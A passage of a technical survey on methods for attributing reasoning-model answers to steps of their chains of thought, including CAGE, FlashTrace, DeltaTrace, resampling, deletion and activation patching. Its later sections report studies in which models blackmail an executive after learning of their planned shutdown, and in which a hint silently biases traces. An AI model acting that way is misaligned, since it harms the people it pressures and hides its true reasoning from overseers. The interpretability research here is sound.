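The remedy is to score the intermediate steps as well and join the links. Suppose a base method gives these invented direct weights, where each row shows how one piece of text divides its dependence among earlier pieces:

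| | Question | S1 | S2 | S3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | 1.0 | | | |
| S2 | 0.7 | 0.3 | | |
| S3 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.6 | |
| Answer | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Answer, all paths | 1.0 | 0.174 | 0.58 | 0.8 |

The weight of a path is the product of its link weights. S2 influences the answer directly with 0.1 and through S3 with 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48, so its total is 0.58. S1 reaches the answer only through S2, so its total is 0.58 × 0.3 = 0.174. The question gets 0.1 directly, 0.32 through S3, 0.406 through S2 and 0.174 through S1, for a total of 1.

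S2 has risen from 0.1 to 0.58, but S3 still ranks first. The totals don't identify the origin step, but they show that S3 received more influence from S2 than from the question, so S2 is the next line to check.

For a long trace, a computer does the same calculation with a matrix A, where A(i, j) is the weight that unit *i* gives to an earlier unit *j*. Multiplying A by itself adds up all paths with two links, a third A gives the paths with three links, and so on:

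Y = A + A² + A³ + … = A(I − A)⁻¹

I is the identity matrix. The series comes to an end because every link leads to earlier text.

The question receives all the credit because each row sums to one and every path ends at the question. This normalisation assumes that a step's content comes entirely from earlier text. S1 states a general rule that the model knew from training, yet its row must still assign 1.0 to the question. If the model multiplied incorrectly in S2, the 26 came from neither S1 nor the question, but S2's row has no entry for that error. The question's total is therefore uninformative. Entering "40 litres" and "8 minutes" as separate units is more useful because it shows how they share the credit.

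Multiplying the links also assumes that every part of a step has the same sources. If a sentence computes one number from S1 and another from S2, and the answer uses only the second, the product still credits S1 with influencing the answer.

### CAGE: a graph on top of any base method

Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, turned this calculation into a method called CAGE. It accepts any base method that can score earlier text for a given output:

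1. For every sentence the model wrote, score all earlier sentences with the base method. If the method scores tokens, average over all pairs of tokens from the two sentences.
2. Set negative scores to zero and divide each row by its sum.
3. Add up all paths with the matrix formula.
4. Take the row of the sentence to be explained and read off the scores of the prompt sentences. For several target sentences, add their rows.

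For a single target, Walker and Ewetz describe a shortcut that works backwards through the steps. Each addition has to use the updated weights. Once S3 is included, the answer's weight on S2 rises from 0.1 to 0.58, and the next addition needs the new value. The sum they write out uses the original weights, which would cover only paths of one or two links and give the question a weight of 0.49.

They compared CAGE with what they call row attribution, which uses the same base method but keeps only the direct scores from the output to the prompt. The models were Llama 3 with 3 and 8 billion parameters and Qwen 3 with 4 and 8 billion. In one test, the models solved arithmetic word problems with the line "Unrelated sentence." inserted between the real sentences. The measure was coverage, the fraction of relevant sentences whose share of the credit lies between half and one and a half times an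 even share. The table averages the results over the four models:

| Base method | Coverage, row attribution | Coverage, CAGE |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Attention × integrated gradients | 0.36 | 0.39 |
| Masking a sentence, change in distribution | 0.41 | 0.47 |
| Replacing words with plausible alternatives | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| Masking a sentence, drop in log probability | 0.23 | 0.43 |

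Walker and Ewetz report an average improvement of 40%, but nearly all of it comes from the last two base methods, which started with much lower scores. With integrated gradients, the gain is small and disappears on the two 8-billion-parameter models. Coverage is also a lenient measure. In their printed example, every second sentence is a distractor, yet an attribution that gave all sentences equal credit would score a perfect 1.

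The other measure is the area under the perturbation curve as prompt sentences are removed in order of score, where a smaller area is better. CAGE had the smaller area in all 120 comparisons, which also covered multi-step questions from MorehopQA and a task of listing facts from the prompt. The average gains were 11% to 16%, though some differences were as small as 0.001. This consistency is good evidence that including intermediate steps improves the ranking of prompt sentences, but the evidence comes from short solutions. In the word problem printed in the paper, for example, the answer is the model's ninth sentence.

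Walker and Ewetz give no running times. CAGE must score every sentence of the trace and not just the answer, so its running time depends mainly on the base method. Masking is relatively fast, because one forward pass with a sentence masked gives that sentence's effect on all later sentences. Integrated gradients can take over 10 hours for a generation of 5,000 tokens, according to Pan and colleagues.

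### FlashTrace: important reasoning tokens become the next target

Pan and colleagues designed FlashTrace to avoid this cost. Instead of scoring each step of the trace separately, it combines many tokens into one target:

1. Run the model once over the question, trace and answer, and keep its activations and attention weights.
2. In each layer, add up the vectors of the answer tokens. Score every earlier token by how much this sum would shrink without that token's contribution.
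3. Use the resulting scores of the trace tokens as weights, add up the trace tokens' vectors with those weights, and score the earlier text again for this new target. Pan and colleagues call each such repetition a hop.
4. For each question token, add the scores from all rounds, reducing each later score by the share of credit that had gone to the trace before it.

With *y* for the summed target vector and *c* for one token's contribution to it, the score in step 2 is

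score = max(0, ‖y‖ − ‖y − c‖)

where the double bars here stand for the sum of the absolute entries. If *y* is (4, 2) and *c* is (3, 1), removing *c* shrinks the size from 6 to 2, so the score is 4. If *c* is (−1, 0), removing it increases the size to 7, and the score is zero.

FlashTrace is fast because a head's contribution is an attention weight times a vector that depends only on the source token. It can therefore add up the attention weights from all the target tokens and multiply the vector once, while older methods repeat the work for each target token. For a target of 5,000 tokens, FlashTrace took under 20 seconds, compared with over 38 minutes for Information Flow Routes (IFR), the older method whose scoring it uses. Pan and colleagues measured these times on five GPUs with 80 GB of memory each.

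The number of hops determines how far back the method traces credit. If the summed vectors mixed exactly in proportion to their weights, the question in the tank problem would have 0.10 of the credit after the first round, 0.49 after one hop, about 0.86 after two and 1 after three. Pan and colleagues used one hop in their main experiments because they found it sufficient. One hop gives S2 its full 0.58 in the tank trace, but in a longer trace it would miss most of the credit for steps near the beginning.

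To measure what the shortcuts lose, they also ran an exhaustive version that scores every reasoning token separately at each hop. On MorehopQA, it took 11.2 seconds, compared with 0.72 for FlashTrace. The area under the perturbation curve (lower is better) was 0.146 for IFR, 0.128 for FlashTrace and 0.116 for the exhaustive version, so FlashTrace achieved about three fifths of the exhaustive version's improvement over IFR.

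In *Tracing the Evidence*, Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that tracing a limited number of hops misses evidence that spreads over many weak paths. They study models that reason about images. In a single illustrative example, the image patch showing an officer's cap ranked 164th of 176 by direct attribution, 51st by its strongest path and 2nd when they added up all paths. Their method gets better benchmark results than FlashTrace, but it also computes the links differently, so those results don't isolate the effect of the extra paths.

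The gain over IFR depends on the task and on how it is measured. On MATH problems, FlashTrace reduced the area only from 0.354 to 0.348 with Qwen3-8B, but from 0.435 to 0.391 with Llama-3.1-8B. The strongest result was on variable tracking, in which the model follows a chain of assignments through a long text. FlashTrace placed 51% to 76% of the relevant tokens in the top 10%, while IFR placed only 14% to 25% there. *DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) repeated this comparison but ranked only the tokens of the passage itself. With the same 10% limit, IFR found 81% and 70% of the relevant tokens on two of the tasks, and FlashTrace, now with three hops, found 72% and 68%. IFR may have scored lower in the first comparison because it attributed influence to the instructions around the passage, not because it failed to follow the chain.

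### DeltaTrace: signed scores from two runs

CAGE and FlashTrace both discard negative scores. Liang and colleagues keep them by starting from a change that they can measure:

1. Choose the prompt tokens to explain and make a second prompt in which the model's end-of-text marker replaces each of them.
2. Run the model on both prompts, each followed by the same trace and answer, and record the difference in the log probability of that response.
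3. Go backwards through the network once and divide the difference among the inputs of each operation until it reaches the prompt tokens.

An ordinary backward pass uses the gradient at the original input. DeltaTrace uses the slope of the straight line between the two runs:

slope = (output in original run − output in second run) / (input in original run − input in second run)

Like integrated gradients, DeltaTrace can score an input even where the function has become flat. When an operation multiplies two changing quantities, such as attention weights and values, DeltaTrace splits their joint effect equally between them. The token scores always add up to the measured difference, so an analyst can sum them over a phrase or sentence.

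The total is measured, but how it is divided among tokens still depends on the rules. For the product 2 × 3 × 4, with zero as the reference, the equal split gives the same order-dependent scores that You et al. objected to in relevance propagation.

DeltaTrace also deals with absorbed credit, but it treats the trace and the answer together as the target instead of building links between steps. Masking "8 minutes" in the tank question would hardly affect the answer while S3 stays fixed, but it would make S2 less likely, and the score includes that change. But every step counts fully, whether or not the answer depended on it, so a prompt word that mattered only for an approach the model later abandoned can get a high score. An analyst could get signed scores for one link by treating S1 and S2 as part of the prompt and S3 as the response, but Liang and colleagues tested only prompt tokens.

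They compared DeltaTrace with one-hop FlashTrace on the 1,243 examples that Pan and colleagues had released, using Qwen3-8B and the newer Qwen3.5-9B. The table shows the area under the perturbation curve for four of the 13 tasks:

| Task | FlashTrace, Qwen3-8B | DeltaTrace, Qwen3-8B | FlashTrace, Qwen3.5-9B | DeltaTrace, Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 0.349 | 0.232 | 0.378 | 0.264 |
| MorehopQA | 0.128 | 0.070 | 0.209 | 0.143 |
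| HotpotQA | 0.033 | 0.028 | 0.215 | 0.147 |
| Retrieving eight items | 0.352 | 0.429 | 0.370 | 0.403 |

DeltaTrace did better on 10 of the 13 tasks with the first model and on 9 with the second. Part of this advantage may come from the test, which masks tokens with the same marker and scores the same full response that DeltaTrace uses to compute its scores. On 16 examples with Qwen3-8B, DeltaTrace took 11.4 seconds in total and needed 18.8 GB of memory, compared with 12.2 seconds and 21.5 GB for FlashTrace.

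### Where a chain of scores misleads

Errors compound along a path. Suppose that at every link, 90% of the weight goes to text that the model really used and 10% to text that it did not. After ten links, only about 35% of the credit has followed genuine links throughout. The total is still 1, so the analyst cannot detect the problem from the result. *How Does Reasoning Flow?* (2026), which traces answers through a graph of attention weights, warns that very long contexts may make such graphs noisier and suggests adapting the method for contexts of 16,000 tokens or more. Some reasoning models write traces of about that length.

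Dropping negative scores also removes evidence about steps that made the answer less likely. Suppose the tank trace contained the line "Check: 3 × 8 should be 24" before S3, and the model ignored it and still answered 14. The line made 14 less likely, so its score would be negative, and CAGE would set it to zero. The analyst could not tell from the scores that the model had the right product available. Two negative links in a row can also support the answer, as when one step weakens an objection to it, and CAGE loses this path too.

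Walker and Ewetz drop the signs because negative values made their totals oscillate or grow out of control. Their ablation gives limited support for that choice. On MorehopQA with Qwen3-8B and masking as the base method, the area was 0.186 for standard CAGE, 0.212 without the division by row sums, and 0.214 when they also kept the signs. Removing the division therefore caused most of the worsening. They did not test a version that keeps the signs and divides each row by the sum of its absolute values.

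A path of high scores also doesn't show that one step caused the next. In one example from Walker and Ewetz, the output lists facts 2, 3 and 5 from the prompt, and they use CAGE to explain the last two items. CAGE attributes some of the influence to fact 2, which they interpret as the model keeping track of what it had already listed. But they had chosen which facts to list, so the model never had to avoid repeating one. Any positive weight between one list item and the previous one, perhaps just because they share a format, would produce the same path.

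As with Step-Saliency, even accurate weights would not identify the mistake in the tank trace, since S3 would probably depend on S2 just as much if S2 were correct. The main evaluations of CAGE, FlashTrace and DeltaTrace also test only how well these methods rank parts of the prompt, not whether the scores of intermediate steps help locate where an error began. An analyst can use the paths to decide which lines to check first, but not to confirm that one of them caused the answer.

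## Removing, masking and resampling steps

To learn whether a line caused the answer, an analyst has to change it and see what the model does. There are several ways to do this, and they can give opposite results for the same step because they hold different parts of the trace fixed:

| Intervention | Text before the step | Text after the step |
|---|---|---|
| Forced answering | Stays | Missing, because the model answers at once |
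| Resampling | Stays | The model writes it again |
| Masking or deleting one step | Stays | Stays |
| Activation patching | Stays | Stays, but some activations come from another run |

### Forcing an early answer

Lanham and colleagues (2023) ran early experiments of this kind in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, before reasoning models with long traces existed. Zhang and colleagues list the four manipulations used in that paper: asking for the answer early, introducing errors, paraphrasing the chain and adding filler tokens. If the model gives the same answer when asked halfway through, it didn't need the second half. If it gives the same answer despite an introduced error, it either ignored the altered line or corrected it. A paraphrase that changes the answer suggests that the model relied on the wording as well as the meaning. If filler works as well as real steps,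 the model probably benefited from the extra computation and not from the content.

Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues cite this work as evidence that larger models may rely less on their stated reasoning than smaller ones. Zhang and colleagues found something similar when they replaced the whole trace with a sentence declaring that the thinking was finished. On MATH-500, reasoning raised accuracy by about 10% in the three distilled models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, but by only about 5% in the full DeepSeek-R1. Because the prompt told the models to reason step by step in both conditions, they could still work out a solution in the answer itself, so the comparison may understate how much they need written steps.

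Tests on a whole reasoning trace can't show which step matters. Bogdan and colleagues therefore interrupted the distilled 14-billion-parameter Qwen model after every sentence and, 100 times at each position, appended a phrase that made it state a final answer. They measured a sentence's importance by how much the answers given just after it diverged from those given just before it. Sentences that calculate something scored highest.

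Forced answering can work well in a short trace. If the analyst interrupts the tank trace after S1, the model has to multiply and subtract without writing anything down, and its answers may vary. After S2, most of them would be 14. But forced answering doesn't capture the value of a step whose effect depends on text the model has yet to write, such as a good plan, which helps little if the model has to answer before carrying it out.

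### Resampling from a step

Resampling lets the model carry on. To score sentence *i*, Bogdan and colleagues keep everything before it and have the model write from there to the end 100 times, so that a new sentence Tᵢ takes the place of the original Sᵢ. Another 100 continuations start just after Sᵢ and therefore contain it. The score compares the two sets of answers:

importance(Sᵢ) = D( p(answer | Tᵢ replaces Sᵢ and differs in meaning) ‖ p(answer | Sᵢ stays) )

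D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The method uses each set of continuations twice, because those that keep sentence 12 also replace sentence 13. Even so, a trace of 144 sentences needs about 14,400 continuations.

The researchers require the new sentence to differ in meaning because the model often writes nearly the same sentence again, which doesn't show what would happen without it. They use a small language model to turn both sentences into vectors, and keep a continuation only if the vectors' cosine similarity, which measures how closely they point in the same direction, is below 0.8, the median in their data.

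For the tank, suppose that 96 of 100 continuations answer 14 and four answer 16 when S2 stays. When a different line replaces S2, 90 answer 16 and ten answer 14. Then

importance(S2) = 0.90 × log(0.90/0.04) + 0.10 × log(0.10/0.96) = 2.802 − 0.226 ≈ 2.58

The score is measured in nats because it uses natural logarithms. It depends heavily on rare outcomes. If only one of the continuations with S2 had answered 16, a difference that could easily be due to chance, the score would be 3.82. If none had, the score would be infinite, so an analyst has to add a small count to every outcome or treat such cases separately.

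The twenty traces consist of one correct and one incorrect trace for each of ten problems that the model solves in 25% to 75% of attempts. GPT-4o assigned every sentence to one of eight categories. The examples paraphrase the trace about the base-16 number 66666, apart from the last:

| Category | What the sentence does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Problem setup | Restates the question | I need to find how many bits the number has |
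| Plan generation | Decides what to do next | Let me convert it to decimal |
| Fact retrieval | Recalls a fact or a detail of the problem | Each base-16 digit corresponds to four bits |
| Active computation | Calculates or rearranges | 6 × 65,536 = 393,216 |
| Uncertainty management | Expresses doubt or backtracks | There's a discrepancy here |
| Result consolidation | Gathers intermediate results | That makes five digits in total |
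| Self checking | Verifies earlier work | Let me check my calculations again |
| Final answer emission | States the answer | The answer is 19 |

Computation accounts for 32.7% of the sentences, planning for 15.5% and uncertainty management for 14.0%. Planning and uncertainty management scored higher than computation and fact retrieval with resampling, although computation had ranked first with forced answering. The distilled 8-billion-parameter Llama model showed the same pattern.

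Both results make sense. A calculation supplies a number that the model needs for its forced answer, so forced answers change as soon as the calculation appears. But if the analyst removes the calculation and lets the model continue, the model usually repeats it and gets the same number. A plan is harder to predict from the preceding text, and a different plan leads to different calculations. In the base-16 trace, the chance of a correct answer falls steadily from sentence 6 to sentence 12, as the model's reasoning leads toward the wrong answer, 20 bits. In sentence 13 the model proposes converting the number to decimal, and the chance of reaching the correct answer, 19, rises sharply. Forcing an answer at that point doesn't reveal the change, because the model has not done the conversion yet.

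These are averages over categories, and an arithmetic slip can be an exception. A correct product scores low because the model would have got it anyway, but "3 × 8 = 26" scores high if the model usually writes 24 there. If it nearly always writes 26, few of the resampled continuations will contain a different line, and Bogdan and colleagues warn that the estimates become unreliable with fewer than about ten. Resampling is therefore better at finding occasional mistakes than ones the model makes every time. For those, the analyst has to write the correction in.

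The filter also needs adapting for such errors. Two sentences that differ by one digit have very similar vectors, so "3 × 8 = 24" would probably count as having the same meaning as "3 × 8 = 26". The analyst would then discard the continuations that show the effect of a correct product. Comparing the numbers directly avoids this.

The same continuations can show how one sentence affects a later one. The score is the share of continuations with Sᵢ that contain a sentence similar to the later one, minus the same share for continuations without Sᵢ, so unlike the divergence it can be negative. In one of the incorrect traces, the problem is to find how many more 4s than 8s a printer needs to number a book's pages from 1 to 488. The correct answer is 90, from 188 fours and 98 eights. The model counts 48 fours in the units place instead of 49 and gets 89.

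Sentence 64 of this trace, which states that the difference seems large, makes five later checking sentences 25 to 32 percentage points more likely. One of these, sentence 83, proposes recounting the fours in the hundreds place. An earlier sentence that added up the fours made this recount 22 points less likely. But the model's count for the hundreds place was already right. The scores explain well how the model came to check its work, but an analyst still has to notice that it checked the wrong place.

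Resampling one trace this heavily explains only that trace. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) also looked for the kinds of sentences that tend to matter across many traces. They had Qwen3-8B decide whether to interview a job applicant and generated 500 traces for each version of a résumé. They resampled only once from each sentence and pooled sentences with similar meanings. Statements that the applicant was overqualified made a no more likely. Traces containing the sentence "Therefore, the answer is no" ended in a no 99% of the time, but the sentence had almost no effect because the preceding text had already settled the decision.

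### Steps that come back and causes without a single step

After a sentence is replaced, the model may still restate its content later in the trace. If S2 is replaced but the model writes its "3 × 8 = 26" again two lines later, ordinary resampling will make S2 look unimportant. Macar and colleagues look for the closest match to the removed sentence in the new text. If the match is similar enough, they resample again from there and repeat until nothing similar appears. The number of rounds this takes is the sentence's resilience. They also recalculate importance using only the continuations where the content never returns.

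They applied this to a scenario by Lynch and colleagues in which a model reads company emails and learns that the company is about to shut it down and that the executive in charge is having an affair. The researchers collected 20 traces that ended in blackmail from each of four open reasoning models, ranging from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model to DeepSeek-R1. Sentences about self-preservation disappeared after roughly one to four rounds, and their recalculated importance was only about 0.001 to 0.003. Sentences that planned the blackmail scored higher. Ordinary importance, by contrast, had been about the same for every kind of sentence.

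It also makes the scores harder to interpret, because it selects continuations by what happens later in them. In the tank problem, the model multiplied correctly in most of the continuations where 26 never returns, and nearly all of these continuations will end at 16. A high score shows that reaching 14 depends on the 26, but it is weaker evidence about whether S2 in particular was responsible for it.

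Some wrong answers don't originate in a single reasoning step. Macar and colleagues found this when they returned to the hint experiment with the distilled 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. They chose 40 MMLU questions on which a hint giving a professor's opinion made the suggested wrong answer at least ten percentage points more likely. For each question, they picked one trace that gave this answer without mentioning the hint. They then removed the hint from the question and had the model continue the trace 100 times from its first sentence, 100 times from its first two, and so on.

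The share of hinted answers usually rose gradually, without a jump at any one sentence. Across all the collected traces, the word "Wait" was also 30% less common when the model had seen a hint. The researchers call this nudged reasoning, meaning that the hint slightly biases many choices, such as which fact to recall or whether to reconsider, but no single choice looks wrong enough for the model to backtrack immediately. An analyst searching such a trace for a false line may not find one.

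### Masking or deleting a step while the rest stays

Resampling measures total effects, so its score for S2 includes everything that follows from S2. To isolate single links, Bogdan and colleagues use attention suppression. They keep the finished text, block all attention to one sentence in every layer and head, and run the model over the text again. They then measure how far its predictions for each later token diverge from the original ones. The logarithm of this divergence, averaged over the tokens of a later sentence, is the score for the link between the blocked sentence and the later one.

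In the base-16 trace, the strongest links connect the steps of a self-correction. Sentence 12 is a plan to check the model's answer of 20, sentence 43 gives 19, sentence 65 is a question about why the two differ, and sentence 66 is a possible explanation, that leading zeros don't count. Suppressing sentence 12 affects sentences 43 and 66, and suppressing sentence 43 affects sentence 65. Attention from receiver heads had identified some of the same sentences, but it could not show which ones influenced which others.

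AttriCoT, the method of Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues, deletes a unit from the text instead of hiding it, and does the same for each part of the question. After each deletion, it records the mean log probability per token of every remaining unit that the model wrote. It then fits a linear model for each such unit *t*:

mean log P(unit *t*) ≈ γ + Σ β(i, t) × present(i), summed over all earlier units *i*

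Here present(i) is 1 if unit *i* is in the text and 0 if AttriCoT has deleted it, γ is a constant, and β(i, t) is the importance of unit *i* for unit *t*.

The number of forward passes grows only in proportion to the number of units, because one pass gives the probabilities of all the tokens in a text. Deleting S1 and running the model once shows the effect on S2, S3 and the answer. A trace of 144 sentences therefore takes 144 passes, plus one for each part of the question and one for the original text, to score all 10,296 pairs of sentences.

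When the analyst deletes one unit at a time, the linear fit has as many coefficients as distinct observations. Each β therefore equals the drop in log probability caused by deleting that unit, unless the analyst adds the optional penalty that shrinks coefficients. The linear model adds something beyond these drops only when the analyst also deletes pairs of units, as in a variant of AttriCoT that uses twice as many passes.

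Suppose that deleting S2 from the tank trace lowers the mean log probability of S3 from −0.20 to −1.90, because nothing in the remaining text accounts for the 26. The score of S2 for S3 is then 1.70. The probability of the answer hardly changes, since S3 still contains the 14, so the score of S2 for the answer is close to zero. Resampling, however, gave S2 a score of 2.58 for the same answer. Deletion measures the direct effect of S2 on the answer, while resampling measures its total effect, which runs through S3. With AttriCoT, an analyst can still trace the answer back to S2 by reading two entries, one showing that the answer depends on S3 and another showing that S3 depends on S2.

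Repetition is common in traces where the model checks its own work. Wang and colleagues gave it as a reason to prefer integrated gradients to removal, and it also affects AttriCoT. If the line "So 26 litres drain away" followed S2, it and S2 would both score near zero, although S3 needs at least one of them. Deleting both would reveal the dependence, but a linear model adds up separate contributions, so it can't represent the dependence properly. Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues list this limitation among the weaknesses of their method and suggest models with logical combinations of units as an alternative.

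### Pruning many steps at once

Pruning experiments delete many tokens or sentences at once and test whether the model still answers correctly. Bogdan and colleagues cite earlier work in which deleting or rewriting many sentences had little effect on accuracy. ATTNPO found the same for the steps with the lowest attention scores.

Such a result shows that the remaining text is enough to produce the answer. The deleted steps may still have mattered, because the model may have needed one of them to write the next. A program that pruned the tank trace by each step's effect on the answer would keep S3 and delete S2, the origin step. This is fine if the aim is a shorter trace, but someone looking for an error should search the full trace.

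### Copying activations between runs

Activation patching leaves the text unchanged and replaces the model's internal vectors at chosen positions and layers with vectors from a run on another question. If the output moves towards the other question's answer, the original output depended on information at those positions and layers.

Zhang and colleagues used paired questions, such as whether a pentagon has 5 or 6 sides and the same question about a hexagon. They padded the two traces to equal length and put the same concluding phrase at the same position in both, changing only the number. They then copied the activations at that number from one run to the other. They scored the effect on the answer from 0 (no effect) to 1 (the answer flipped).

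In the example they show, patching the number in the trace moved the output by up to about 0.5, which they call highly effective. But if the model's confidence in its answer was the same in both runs, a value of 0.5 means that 5 and 6 were equally likely, so other positions must have carried some of the information. In all three distilled models, patching the number had less effect in later layers, while patching the last token before the answer had more. This suggests that the information moves from the trace to the answer in the middle layers, roughly where the researchers had found the reasoning-focus heads.

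Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, used simpler problems to find out when a model reaches its answer. A typical problem is "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3; A = ?". They tested nine models with 3 to 34 billion parameters and gave them three worked examples with the steps written out. None of these models writes the long traces that reasoning models do.

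A separate probe, trained for each position and layer, predicted a variable's value from the activations. In Qwen2.5-7B, the best probe before the chain began was correct only 17.9% of the time for A and 50.5% for B, which takes a single addition. During the chain, probe accuracy reached at least 97% for A and 100% for B, and results were similar in the other models. The models therefore computed the intermediate values while writing the chain, rather than writing it to justify an answer they had already computed. Probes never became accurate for a variable that the problem mentioned but did not require.

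The researchers then patched the activations of Qwen2.5-7B, one equation and four layers at a time. Patching the chain of thought could change the final answer to that of another problem, while patching the question had little effect. The final value of A depended on the last equation, "A = 1 + 5", not on the earlier "B = 5", which the researchers call a recency bias. They conclude that the chain is faithful, at least for problems the model can't solve without writing out steps.

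Some of the recency effect comes from the experiment's design. Kudo and colleagues kept the written steps fixed while they patched activations, so changing the activations at "B = 5" could not change the 5 in "A = 1 + 5". Like deleting a step but keeping the later text, this kind of patching can miss an origin step that has its influence through the text written after it.

Their probes may be more useful for diagnosis. When Llama-3.2-3B wrote a wrong value, the probe had often read the correct value at an earlier position. The researchers don't know why the model then wrote something else. But the probes could help an analyst tell whether the model miscalculated or had the right value and didn't write it, which the text of the trace doesn't show.

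### Text that the model would not have written

An edited trace may contain text that the model would never have produced, and its response to that text may be weak evidence of how it normally reasons. Bogdan and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem with attention suppression, which makes the model process information unlike anything it normally receives.

Macar and colleagues tested how much this matters. They call an edit on-policy if the model could plausibly have written it after the preceding text, and off-policy otherwise. In the blackmail scenario and a related one about whistleblowing, they inserted sentences that might discourage the behaviour, for example by expressing doubt or raising an ethical concern. The off-policy sentences were handwritten or came from other traces, by the same model or a different one. For the on-policy version, the researchers sampled many candidates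 from the model at that point and kept those with the intended meaning. They first looked at the text immediately after the insertion:

| Source of the sentence | Blackmail: ignored | Blackmail: plan changed | Whistleblowing: ignored | Whistleblowing: plan changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten | 24.5% | 64.7% | 14.0% | 78.5% |
| Another model's trace | 26.1% | 64.2% | 25.7% | 70.5% |
| Same model, another trace | 27.6% | 62.0% | 17.8% | 77.8% |
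| Sampled at this point | 11.4% | 67.4% | 7.1% | 87.4% |

The model ignored off-policy sentences about two to four times as often as on-policy ones. The share of changed plans differed less, especially for blackmail. Final outcomes differed much more, as off-policy insertions mostly had effects near zero, while some on-policy insertions reduced blackmail or whistleblowing by up to 100%. Inserting sentences at random positions gave similar results.

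A model's continuation depends only on the preceding text, so a sentence has the same effect whether the model sampled it or a researcher typed it. However, a typed sentence may fit the surrounding text less well. In one case, the researchers inserted "Actually, I'm not sure about this" after a statement about who held a passcode, and the model went on discussing the passcode. The experiment is good evidence that a badly fitting edit can hide a real influence, but it gives no reason to distrust an edit that the model could easily have written itself.

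Many arithmetic corrections are edits of that kind. "3 × 8 = 24" follows S1 naturally, and an analyst can confirm this by checking its log probability or by resampling until the model writes it. Deleting S2 while keeping S3 is more questionable, because the model then reads a subtraction that uses a number no earlier step produced. All scores computed while keeping the later text share this problem to some extent, since the model wrote that text in response to the step that is now missing.

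Corrections to a plan or an assumption are harder to fit into the existing reasoning, and the evidence from decisions about blackmail may not show how large this problem is in mathematics. If the model continues from a corrected line and still gives the wrong answer, the analyst should check whether the new text uses the correction before concluding that the original step was harmless.

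## Testing an attribution and choosing a method

Attention, gradients, deletion and resampling can each rank a different step of the same trace first, so an analyst needs to check a ranking before acting on it. In *Position*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used explanation methods. Asked about difficulties, 44.1% said they didn't know how to check the quality of an explanation. More of them had chosen a method because it was easy to implement or well documented (52.9%) than because rigorous research supported it (29.4%). The sample is small, but it suggests that people often choose methods for convenience.

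### Perturbation curves

To draw a perturbation curve, the analyst removes the highest-ranked step, runs the model over the remaining text and records how far the target's log probability has fallen. They then remove the second step as well, then the third, and so on. If the ranking is faithful, most of the drop comes early. Here is an invented case with two rankings of the same steps:

| Steps removed | Drop in log probability, ranking A | Drop in log probability, ranking B |
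|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 1.6 | 1.6 |

The area under each curve summarises it in one number. Joining the points with straight lines, starting from a drop of zero, gives

Area A = (0 + 1.2)/2 + (1.2 + 1.5)/2 + (1.5 + 1.6)/2 = 3.5

Area B = (0 + 0.1)/2 + (0.1 + 0.4)/2 + (0.4 + 1.6)/2 = 1.3

Suppose the two rankings contain the same three steps in opposite order, and the steps have separate effects of 1.2, 0.3 and 0.1 that add up. Random orders of these steps would have an average area of 2.4, so ranking B is worse than chance. The area needs to be compared with that of random orders because its scale depends on how many steps the analyst removes and how much log probability the target can lose.

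Some studies plot the drop in probability, as here, so a larger area is better. Others plot the remaining probability, so a smaller area is better.

A ranking can have a good curve even if its top step did not introduce the error. If the target is the answer to the tank problem, removing S3 probably lowers the probability of 14 more than removing S2 does, because S3 states the result. A ranking that put the origin step, S2, first would therefore get a worse area under the curve than one that put S3 first. The test keeps the other steps in place, so it mostly checks direct effects.

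### RISE and MAS

RISE and MAS are two standardised versions of this test. RISE comes from work by Petsiuk and colleagues (2018) on explaining black-box models. MAS comes from a 2024 paper by Walker, Ewetz and two colleagues. Yuan and colleagues spell out both for reasoning models. They keep the model's response fixed, mask groups of prompt tokens in order of score, and calculate

f(k) = exp(mean log probability per response token after masking *k* groups)

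r(k) = [f(k) − f(all masked)] / [f(none masked) − f(all masked)]

RISE is the area under r, which starts at 1 and ends at 0. In this deletion test, a smaller area is better. An insertion test starts with everything masked and restores the highest-scoring groups first, so a larger area is better.

RISE depends only on the order of the scores. MAS also checks their sizes. If m(k) is the share of the total score that belongs to tokens still in the text, then

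MAS for deletion = area under r(k) + |r(k) − m(k)|

Suppose an analyst masks "8 minutes", "3 litres" and "40 litres" in the tank question one after another, and r falls from 1 to 0.5, 0.2 and 0. RISE is 0.40. If the phrases have scores of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, MAS is 0.47. If the scores are instead 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05, the order and RISE stay the same, but MAS rises to 0.58 because the first phrase gets more credit than its effect justifies.

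Both metrics can penalise a method for a correct negative score. Yuan and colleagues order tokens by the absolute size of their scores, so a token that strongly opposed the response is masked early. Masking it should raise the response's probability, but they replace any rise in r with the lowest value so far. The curve therefore stays flat for that step, as if the token had no effect. The raw curve is also worth checking when looking for evidence that the model ignored.

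### AttriCoT against suppression, prompting and attention

Most tests of this kind rank only parts of the prompt. Wei and colleagues also ranked the steps of the trace when they evaluated AttriCoT, which deletes one unit at a time. For each unit the model wrote, they removed up to 20% of the earlier units in order of score and measured the drop in its log probability. The table shows the areas for GSM8K, where higher is better:

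| Ranking method | Distilled Llama, 8B | Distilled Qwen, 14B | Distilled Qwen 3, 8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttriCoT | 231 | 217 | 139 | 167 |
| Suppression | 196 | 182 | 123 | 161 |
| Best prompted ranking | 136 | 154 | 62 | 72 |
| Attention-based | 107 | 111 | 66 | 58 |

The suppression entry adapts the method by Bogdan and colleagues, which measures changes in the model's whole distribution over possible tokens. For the prompted rankings, a language model read the trace and ranked the earlier units by importance. The best prompted ranking for the distilled Llama model came from GPT-OSS-120B, which had seen a worked example. Without the example, its area was only 96. So even a much larger model is poor at predicting from the trace which units the smaller model depended on. It may be ranking units by their role in the argument, which may differ from their effect on the model.

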